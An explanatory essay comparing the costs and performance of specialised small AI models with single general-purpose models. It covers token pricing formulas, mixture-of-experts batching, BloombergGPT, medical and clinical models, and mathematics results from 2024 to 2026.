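# Specialised small AI models or single general-purpose models: which way the economics push

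## What small, specialised and general models are, and what they cost to run

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model may have from under a billion parameters to more than a trillion. AI companies usually bill by the token. A business can send all its work to one large general-purpose model or divide it among models that are smaller, cheaper or more specialised. Which option costs less depends on how computers produce tokens, how much work there is, and how fast prices change.

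Suppose a company receives ten million support messages a year, and each message and its reply come to about a thousand tokens, or ten billion tokens in total. The company could pay the maker of a frontier model, one of the most capable models available, to process them all, or pay less to use a smaller general model. It could also pay engineers to fine-tune its own model, which means training an existing model further on examples of the company's support work.

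In October 2025, Airbnb's customer service agent ran on 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and open-source providers, according to *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025). Brian Chesky, the chief executive, said that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap", and seldom used OpenAI's latest models in production. *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (Morningstar, 2026) cites analysts who said that by November 2026 Airbnb's AI was resolving about 40% of support issues without a human, and that support cost per booking had fallen 17% in a year, mostly because of AI. A single model might have saved as much, so these figures don't show that using 13 was better.

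A choice like Airbnb's combines three questions: whether models get smaller, whether they become more specialised, and whether a company uses more of them. Airbnb used more models, but relying on Qwen did not make its AI more specialised, because Qwen is a family of general-purpose models.

A model's size and breadth vary independently. Developers train and sell a generalist model for many unrelated kinds of task, and train or adapt a specialist for a single domain or task. A small model is one that fits on a consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant under about 10 billion parameters. Bloomberg's 2023 finance model was a large specialist, with 50 billion parameters. Many small models are generalists, including Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has one billion parameters and takes up 0.81 gigabytes. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy,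 Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran it on a laptop with prompts for question answering, coding and summarising. They measured speed rather than answer quality, and a model of that size would not be expected to match a frontier model.

### What a token costs

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers that stand for the text so far by its parameters, and adds up the results. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter in use. The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory, and the fetching is often slower than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds the cost of a token from these two parts. Take a model with N parameters of p bytes each, on a chip that reads B bytes and performs C operations a second, and let the chip work on b users' requests at once:

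time per step = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

chip time per token = max( pN / (bB) , 2N / C )

In each line, the first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. Erdil takes the larger of the two because a chip can do both at once. The second line matters most for cost. As b grows, the reading time per token shrinks because one reading of the parameters serves the whole batch, while the arithmetic per token stays the same.

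An H100, the Nvidia chip in Erdil's examples, reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and performs at best about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. For a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, reading the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 16 millionths of a second, so a chip with a single user spends nearly all its time on memory. With 300 users in the batch, each still gets a token every 4.8 milliseconds, but the cost per token falls 300-fold. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the cost per million tokens falls from about $2.70 to just under one cent. Past roughly 300 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, so adding users brings no further saving and makes everyone wait longer.

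Providers charge more than that ideal price. Erdil cites a 2024 market price of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B, at about 400 tokens a second for each user. To reach such speeds, providers split the model across several chips, which lose time exchanging results. Providers also run smaller batches to keep those exchanges short. In addition, chips perform below their specifications, and providers add a margin.

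Goedecke, in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally*, describes how a server processes requests in batches. The server collects queued requests for a short window, combines them into one large multiplication, sends each user the resulting token, and repeats. Chat services typically hold the window open for 5 to 10 milliseconds, while a service built for very large batches might wait 200. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compare the choice to one between a race car and a city bus, which is slower but splits the cost among its passengers.

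Customers can see the trade-off between price and speed in price lists. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, found Microsoft selling a DeepSeek model at 2.5 times DeepSeek's own price, with 25 seconds less delay. The slower service is adequate for email support but not for a voice assistant.

Larger models cost more to run because they need more reading from memory and more arithmetic for each token. For services that strike a typical balance between price and speed, Erdil estimates $0.27 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters. The estimate for the original GPT-4 is $4.53, assuming the architecture that outsiders had inferred. These estimates are for H100s and models from 2023 and 2024, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Size affects speed less than cost. As a rule of thumb, a model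 with four times the parameters runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models roughly fit this, with best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

A provider can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters and $0.23 with 4-bit ones. A provider can also speed up a large model by pairing it with a small one, a method called speculative decoding. The small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all in a single pass, and a rejection rule ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as the large model's own. Erdil estimates that using Llama 3 8B as the drafter doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at the same cost per token. A customer who pays for one large model may therefore be using two models, which makes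 it harder to count how many models a company runs.

These equations don't include the number of subjects a model covers. A model that handles only refund policy costs as much per token as a general-purpose model with the same design and traffic. Specialising a model saves money only if it lets a company do the same work with fewer parameters.

Each token of an incoming support message should cost less than each token of the reply, because a model can process the message's tokens in parallel but must write the reply one token at a time. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output. Long conversations raise the cost, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and must read them again for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not spread this cost. With Mistral Large 2, a model of 123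 billion parameters, a conversation of 100,000 tokens means reading 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token, which alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens on Erdil's figures.

### Mixture of experts

The models described so far are dense, meaning that each token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a 2026 survey, calls this the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active, meaning that they are used for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

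DeepSeek-V3 is a single generalist model, although the word "expert" suggests a group of specialists. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, stress that it selects experts again for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer, rather than assigning a whole question to one expert.

The arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters, but memory must hold all the parameters, because the next token may need any expert. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 in a standard server of eight H100s. Batching also helps less than in a dense model, where ten users share one reading of the same parameters, because ten users of a mixture of experts mostly need different ones. If each token uses a fraction a of the experts, chosen at random, the chips must read a share 1 − (1 − a)^b of the experts for a batch of b tokens.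 DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 routed experts per layer for each token, or 1 in 32. The table applies Erdil's formula to this case and compares it with a dense model the size of the active experts. It shows the parameters read per token as a share of all the routed experts' parameters.

| Tokens in the batch | Mixture of experts | Dense model of the active size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.31% |
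| 100 | 0.96% | 0.031% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.0031% |

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the first ten users save almost nothing by sharing a batch. A dense model on an H100 reaches full efficiency at about 300 tokens per batch, a figure also given by Epoch AI, a research institute. DeepSeek-V3 needs a batch 32 times as large, or nearly 10,000 tokens, for each expert to receive 300. Newer chips with faster arithmetic raise this threshold further. *LatentMoE*, a 2026 paper on the design of mixture-of-experts models, puts it at 1,418 tokens per expert in a 4-bit example, while services that must answer quickly reach a few hundred.

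Personal devices are at the far end of this scale, serving one user each. Alfarizy and colleagues compared OLMoE, which uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, with small dense models. On an Apple laptop, OLMoE ran about 10% slower than Llama-3.2-1B, which is unsurprising given its slightly larger active size. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with 8 gigabytes of memory, it ran 31% slower, used 2.1 times the energy per token and filled the memory. Tests of one mixture-of-experts model on two devices are limited evidence, but the memory result follows from the design and should hold for other such models.

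Data centres can run into the same trouble when conversations are long. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, describe a double penalty for mixture-of-experts models. Routing splits each batch among the experts, and the idle experts take up memory that could have held more users' caches, which makes the batch smaller. They calculate that a dense model of the same quality as DeepSeek-V3 would produce 4.5 times as many tokens when each conversation runs to 128,000 tokens. They did not measure this, and training the dense model would take more computing power. They suggest getting round this with distillation, which means training the mixture of experts first and then training a dense model on its outputs.

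With heavy traffic and shorter texts, the design is cheap to run. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from each eight-chip server in a cluster of 96 H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about 20 cents per million output tokens, excluding the cost of reading the input. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at $0.156 per million output tokens on Nvidia racks that join 72 chips in one fast network, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. So a model more than a hundred times the size of Llama 3 8B can cost less per token than Llama 3 8B did on the 2024 market, provided that thousands of people use it at once.

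A model's advertised parameter count is a poor guide to what it costs to run. Epoch AI concludes that a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. When replies must come fast, a model that uses one expert in eight costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size.

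### Scale, scope and the break-even volume

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company produces, while a running cost grows with each unit. Economies of scale arise when more output spreads a fixed cost over more units. Batching is one example, because the requests in a batch share the fixed cost of reading the parameters. Engineering work is another. Shan and colleagues found that software changes alone raised the output of one type of Nvidia chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 1.7 times in six weeks, at the same power and the same speed for each user. Programmers around the world did that work once, and everyone who uses the model on those chips can benefit. A company with an unusual model of its own would have to pay for such work itself, although one that fine-tunes a popular model keeps most of the benefit.

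The benefit of linking more chips together depends on how fast the system serves each user. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in a 72-chip rack had nearly three times the output of a similar chip in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage almost disappeared, because batches at that speed are small enough to fit on a single server.

Economies of scope arise when one producer can make several things more cheaply than separate producers could. A general model has them for two reasons. Its developer pays for training once and sells the result for translation, programming and customer support, and requests for all these tasks can be processed in the same batches. By Erdil's formula, ignoring the time chips spend exchanging results, ten specialists of 8 billion parameters serving 30 users each at a time would have the same cost per token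 as one generalist of 80 billion parameters serving all 300. The generalist has ten times as many parameters to read, but the cost of reading them is split among ten times as many users. The specialists would need more users per batch before their smaller size saved money.

A company that is weighing up a specialist can reduce much of this to one line. Let F be the cost of building the specialist, s its running cost per million tokens, and g the running cost of the general model it would replace. After V million tokens the company has spent gV on the general model, or F + sV on the specialist. The two are equal when

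V = F / (g − s)

This is the break-even volume. Below it the general model is cheaper, and above it the specialist is.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if F is $200,000, g is $5 and s is $0.50, the specialist saves $4.50 per million tokens and repays its cost after about 44 billion tokens. The company with ten million messages a year would wait nearly four and a half years. If g halves to $2.50, the saving drops to $2.00 and the break-even volume more than doubles to 100 billion tokens, or ten years of messages. If both prices halve, the saving halves too, and the break-even volume is 89 billion tokens. Cheaper computing therefore delays break-even even when both prices fall at the same rate, unless it also cuts the cost of building the specialist.

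The running cost s is uncertain for a small user. A rented H100 at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, however little it is used. At ten billion tokens a year, that is $1.75 per million tokens rather than $0.50. The building cost F may also recur if the company has to retrain its model whenever its products change or a better base model appears.

The value of g depends on which model the company would otherwise have used. Comparing a specialist only with a frontier model can make the specialist look too attractive, because a small general model might also be good enough. A ready-made one costs almost nothing to adopt, so it saves the company money from the first day. If such a model sold for $0.60 per million tokens, the specialist in the example would need to process two trillion tokens to repay its cost. Airbnb's use of Qwen seems to have saved money in this way, through a cheaper model rather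 than a more specialised one.

The formula also assumes that both models do the job equally well, but in support work a small difference in quality can outweigh the whole token bill. At $5 per million tokens, a thousand-token exchange costs half a cent. Suppose a human agent costs $5 per message, also an invented figure. If the specialist passes one more message in a thousand to an agent than the general model does, the extra labour cancels the saving on tokens. If it passes on one fewer, the company saves about as much on labour as it does on tokens, and a specialist that looked too expensive on running costs alone may be worth building.

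## BloombergGPT and medical models: training a specialist from the start

A company can train its own model from scratch, rather than fine-tune an existing one, and choose all the text it learns from. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did this in 2023, hoping for better answers rather than cheaper tokens. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *BloombergGPT* that general models had not replaced specialised ones. In science and medicine, much smaller models trained only on text from the field had beaten general models at tasks in that field. Most of Bloomberg's uses for a language model were in finance, but it had others too, so the team trained one model on a mix of financial and general text.

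### How Bloomberg built its model

The team collected 363 billion tokens of financial text, dated from 2007 to July 2022, and added 345 billion tokens of general text from public collections. Web pages from sites Bloomberg had selected made up 82% of the financial text, while Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up only 1.4%. The rest was news from other outlets, company filings and press releases.

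The team chose the model's size using the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how best to divide a computing budget between more parameters and more training text. For Bloomberg's budget of 1.3 million chip-hours, the estimate was about 50 billion parameters and at least 1.1 trillion tokens, but Bloomberg had only about 700 billion tokens. Adding more general text would have made finance less than half of the total, which the team did not want, and Bloomberg's forty years of archives did not contain enough financial text to make up the difference.

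The final run took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips. Late in the run, the model stopped improving on text held back for testing. The team reduced the size of the training steps three times, then stopped after 569 billion tokens, about 80% of the data. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open-source project, puts the cost at $2.67 million for 650,000 chip-hours. Those hours match the final run alone, so the figure leaves out failed attempts, staff and data. At the earlier example's saving of $4.50 per million tokens, the model would have to process 593 billion tokens to recover the cost of the run, more than it read in training. *FinGPT* also points out that a finance model goes out of date quickly and costs a lot to retrain.

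Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models whose parameters anyone could download. BloombergGPT scored highest on four of five public finance tests and came within 0.2 points of the leader on the fifth. BLOOM, one of the three general models, had 176 billion parameters and used 2.24 times as much computing power in training, but it scored lower than BloombergGPT on all five. The comparison is a little unfair because only a third of BLOOM's training text was English. Even so, training on financial text seems to have made up for a large difference in computing power.

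Stronger general models than these three existed at the time. GPT-3 had used 1.82 times as much computing power as BloombergGPT in 2020, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Bloomberg's paper appeared.

### GPT-4 on the same tasks

In July 2023 a team from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial questions, including Bloomberg's five. Their paper, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and also listed the best small model that researchers had trained for each task. The table gives GPT-4's best score with any of the prompts the team tried. The first six rows show F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses right answers or gives wrong ones. The last two show the percentage of questions answered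 correctly.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences in financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular topic in news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a share | 72.1 | not tested | 72.0 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
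| Finding relations between names in company filings | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 78.0 | not tested | 68.9 |
| The same, over a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests they shared, including a 33-point lead on conversational calculations. It lost on the name-finding test, which had only 98 samples. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models may have led because they were larger.

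The small models roughly matched GPT-4 on sentiment and beat it by 9 to 26 points on headlines, names and relations. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical technique much older than large language models. It scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements but only 17.2 after training on general text, so it was useful only for the kind of document it had been trained on.

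GPT-4's clearest advantages were in calculation, and they depended partly on the prompt. On the financial reports, GPT-4 scored 68.8% when prompted for a direct answer, level with the small model, and 78% when prompted to write out its reasoning first. Human experts scored 91%.

BloombergGPT was therefore worse than a stronger general model at reasoning and worse than much smaller models at labelling text. It may still have been useful inside Bloomberg, since this comparison leaves out the company's 12 private tests, which were drawn from its own work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a bank choosing a model in late 2026 would need to run the tests again with current models.

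### The bitter lesson

Four years before BloombergGPT, the computer scientist Rich Sutton made a general argument against relying on expert knowledge in AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge of a subject would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Doing so often helps at first, but far more computing power becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical research project. Sutton argues that search and learning keep improving with more computing power, while hand-built knowledge does not and can make a system harder to scale up.

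Sutton supports this with the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs that relied on human understanding of the game. He concludes that researchers should build methods of discovery into AI systems rather than what people have already discovered.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity. For instance, networks that label images work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

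Sutton's bitter lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. His examples include programs that could play only chess or only Go. The lesson therefore doesn't imply, as people sometimes assume, that one general model will replace all specialists. BloombergGPT also fits his advice. It learned by predicting the next token, as GPT-4 did, and its developers used their expertise to choose the training text rather than to write rules of finance into the model.

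Sutton's lesson is more of a problem for a specialist model that is not retrained. Financial text gave BloombergGPT an advantage over general models of similar scale, but that advantage stayed fixed while the computing power used to train general models grew. To keep up, Bloomberg would have had to pay for a larger training run every year or two, and it was already short of financial text. The developer of a general model can draw on text from every field and spread the cost of each new run over many uses. This argument goes beyond Sutton's essay, and it would be weaker in a field with plenty of data and enough revenue to pay for repeated training.

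A general model may also learn skills in one field that help in another. GPT-4's lead in financial calculation is consistent with this, but its size and training differed from BloombergGPT's in too many ways to isolate the cause.

### Medical models against general ones

Researchers have tested the same question in medicine, with results up to late 2026. Google built Med-PaLM 2 (2023) by training a general model further on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) recounts that Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% later in 2023 with GPT-4, using a prompting method called Medprompt and no retraining.

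Medprompt searches a bank of practice questions for those most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, with worked answers that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the multiple-choice options shuffled each time, and the software picks the most common answer. Medprompt therefore supplies medical data in the prompt instead of through training. This avoids the cost of training but raises the running cost, because every question needs a long prompt and several answers. The next generation of models made the method largely unnecessary. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did better than GPT-4 with Medprompt even when researchers simply asked it the question.

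Comparing Google's model with OpenAI's can't isolate the effect of medical training, because the two companies started from different models. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing each medical model with the general model it was built from, such as Meditron-70B with Llama 2 70B. They also chose the best prompt for each model and checked whether the differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the text-only medical models, and every one that could also read images, failed to improve consistently on the general models they were built from. When the researchers used one fixed prompt for all models and skipped the statistical tests, medical training looked more useful than it was.

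*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for open models, finding that medical models beat general ones of the same size on every reasoning test. The choice of comparisons may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies included ClinicalCamel-70B, whose makers had trained it on 4,000 MedQA questions, good practice for exam-style tests. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* also compared BioMistral with Llama 2 7B, although BioMistral is based on Mistral 7B. The study found the same weakness in GPT-4 that Li and colleagues had found in finance. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 71.3 at picking out disease names in a text, against 90.0 for the best existing system.

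Exams also differ from the notes doctors write. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than comparable general models. It attributes this partly to their training text, which came mainly from journal articles rather than patient records, and partly to their age, since many were built on general models that were already out of date. Sutton's point about timing applies here, because a team can spend months adapting a model and then find that a newer general one is better. Two mid-sized medical models, MedGemma-27B and Baichuan-M2-32B, gave more encouraging results.

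Medical training may help small models more. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. Google's MedGemma 4B was the smallest, yet it beat three of the five small models from other companies. MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, but not the strongest ones. The best model scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts. MedGemma might have done well partly because Google is good at building small models in general, so comparing it with Google's ordinary models of the same size would be a better test of the medical training.

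### Clinical products

Doctors usually use a model as part of a product, which may also search the medical literature, check the output and link to sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged several systems' answers to questions that clinicians had asked in their work. OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for doctors, ranked first on every measure of quality.

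The study turned the experts' choices into a "worth" for each system and set OpenEvidence's at 1. In this kind of model, ignoring ties, a system with a worth of 0.4 would win about 29% of its comparisons with OpenEvidence (0.4 / (0.4 + 1)).

Other researchers disagree about whether such products beat general models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper titled *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* and another titled *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. Both sides could be right about what they measured, because a general model can do better on exam questions while a product with a good search system does better on questions from clinical practice. A win for a clinical product also doesn't show that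 a medical model beat a general one, since the product may run on a general model and get its medical knowledge from search.

Evidence from daily practice is scarcer. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones there. Researchers have since tested general models on harder clinical work. In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests that included the records of real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

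### Microsoft's panel of doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses cases by having a single general-purpose model play a panel of five doctors, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. The system divides the work into specialist roles without needing more models or narrower ones.

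To test the system, the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The system begins with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, which has the full case file, reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If a test is not in the file, the second model generates a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests and doctor's visits would have cost.

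OpenAI's o3, working alone with a short prompt, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at a medical cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO organising its work, the same model scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184 in a setting that favoured accuracy. The cheaper setting saved more than $5,000 per case by ordering fewer or cheaper tests. These figures exclude the price of tokens, which would have to be very high to matter compared with that saving.

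MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from more detailed instructions rather than from the panel, because the models working alone had only a minimal prompt.

Microsoft published a later version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. The physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists or teams.

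The researchers ran Microsoft's MAI-DxO system on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов reports that much of the improvement in the study came from stronger underlying models, and that MAI-DxO added a further gain. Because MAI-DxO can run on any of these models, Microsoft can switch to a better one, whereas the owner of a specially trained model would have to retrain it.

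### When domain data still pays

Private data is the most obvious reason to train a specialist, but a company does not always need to train on it. If the data consists of facts that change, such as share prices, software can look them up and put them in the prompt. *FinGPT* notes that BloombergGPT could turn ordinary questions into Bloomberg's own query language, which would let a system fetch current figures instead of relying on those in the model's training data. Training makes more sense when private text differs in kind from public text. Patient records are a likely case, given what *BRIDGE* found about models trained on journal articles.

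Unusual formats are another reason. Few public web pages contain Bloomberg's query language, so a general model has seen little of it. The labelling tasks in finance and medicine also required answers in a strict format, and small trained models did best on them. Neither case clearly requires training from scratch, since adapting an existing model may teach it the format at much lower cost.

A general language model has less of an advantage when the input isn't language. Its training data may include a great deal of writing about heart disease but few raw recordings of heartbeats. Microsoft offers separate models for transcription, speech and images alongside its text models. But extra training isn't guaranteed to help, even with these kinds of input. Med-Flamingo, one of the image-reading models that Jeong and colleagues tested, was trained on medical textbooks and journal articles, yet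 it didn't consistently outperform the general model it was built on.

Microsoft is pursuing both approaches in medicine. Its MAI-DxO runs on other companies' general models. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* also describes a frontier model for healthcare, which the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, and expects to use in its Copilot Health product.

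## Mathematics from AlphaProof to general models, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics allows a closer comparison than medicine because developers have tested both specialised and general systems on the same competition. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of 4.5 hours each. Two specialised systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and general models reached gold a year later. By late 2026 general models were also settling research questions that had been open for decades.

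### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

A language model can write a proof that reads well but contains a false step. AlphaProof guarded against this by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Training a model to write in Lean was difficult because people have written far less mathematics in it than in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the team made up for the shortage.

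The team first fine-tuned one of Google's general Gemini models to translate about a million problems into Lean. A second model then searched through possible steps to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the results. The second model trained on each correct proof, which prepared it for harder problems. This learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The algorithm was AlphaZero, which DeepMind had earlier applied to chess, shogi and Go, so AlphaProof fits Sutton's bitter lesson in that it applies a general method to a single subject. Training ran for weeks before the competition and continued during it, when AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the original.

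AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, with a program that worked out what followed from them. For the olympiad's 2024 geometry problem, it added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it finished within 19 seconds of receiving the problem in formal language. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, that language covered 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, so the system could not attempt the rest.

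Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants had solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The systems also had easier conditions than the contestants, since people translated the problems into formal language by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

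AlphaProof was small as well as narrow. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of research problems written in Lean, reports that a slightly updated version has 3 billion parameters. Each step costs little to run on a model of that size, but a search lasting days takes a great many steps.

### General models at the 2025 olympiad

In 2024 DeepMind had also tested an experimental system that reasoned in ordinary language on the problems. A year later it used that approach in the competition, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The news site Maginative reported that it worked within the 4.5-hour limit and explored several approaches at once. IT-Online reported that the olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the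 criteria they used for students.

OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model, based on grading it had arranged itself. The programmer Simon Willison noted that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on the sixth.

OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, while DeepMind gave a general model some preparation for the event. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, DeepMind used new reinforcement learning methods and supplied a collection of worked solutions and some hints on tackling olympiad problems. The preparation doesn't seem to have made the model narrow. Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest, as Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International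 Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The versions may have differed, but DeepMind had not needed to build a separate system for each subject.

The rise from 28 points to 35 is weak evidence for general models by itself, because the problems were new and the whole field had advanced for a year. The change in conditions is stronger evidence, since the general models needed no human translators and finished in hours rather than days.

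### Three research results from 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

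Erdős's own arrangement, a rescaled square grid, uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more pairs at distance one. The tools came from algebraic number theory, a very different field from the geometry of points on a plane. A system such as AlphaGeometry 2 could not have expressed the argument, because its language was built for olympiad geometry.

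OpenAI (2026) calls the model a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it a framework for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. The model may still have had substantial mathematical training, since developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Even so, this is the clearest case among the three results here of a general-purpose model working alone.

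Anthropic's result in October concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. Most computer scientists believed that any method would need a number of steps exponential in n, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

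An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's general model, found the core of the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. At an assumed price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $700, not counting input or any failed attempts. The paper's account of the discovery doesn't describe the model's training, so the model could have been tuned for mathematics. AI models wrote the Lean version of the proof and other instances of them reviewed it, according to the paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

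Anthropic has used larger teams of copies elsewhere. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, according to Anthropic, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 Claude subagents and found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. The subagents were all copies of one general-purpose model with different assignments.

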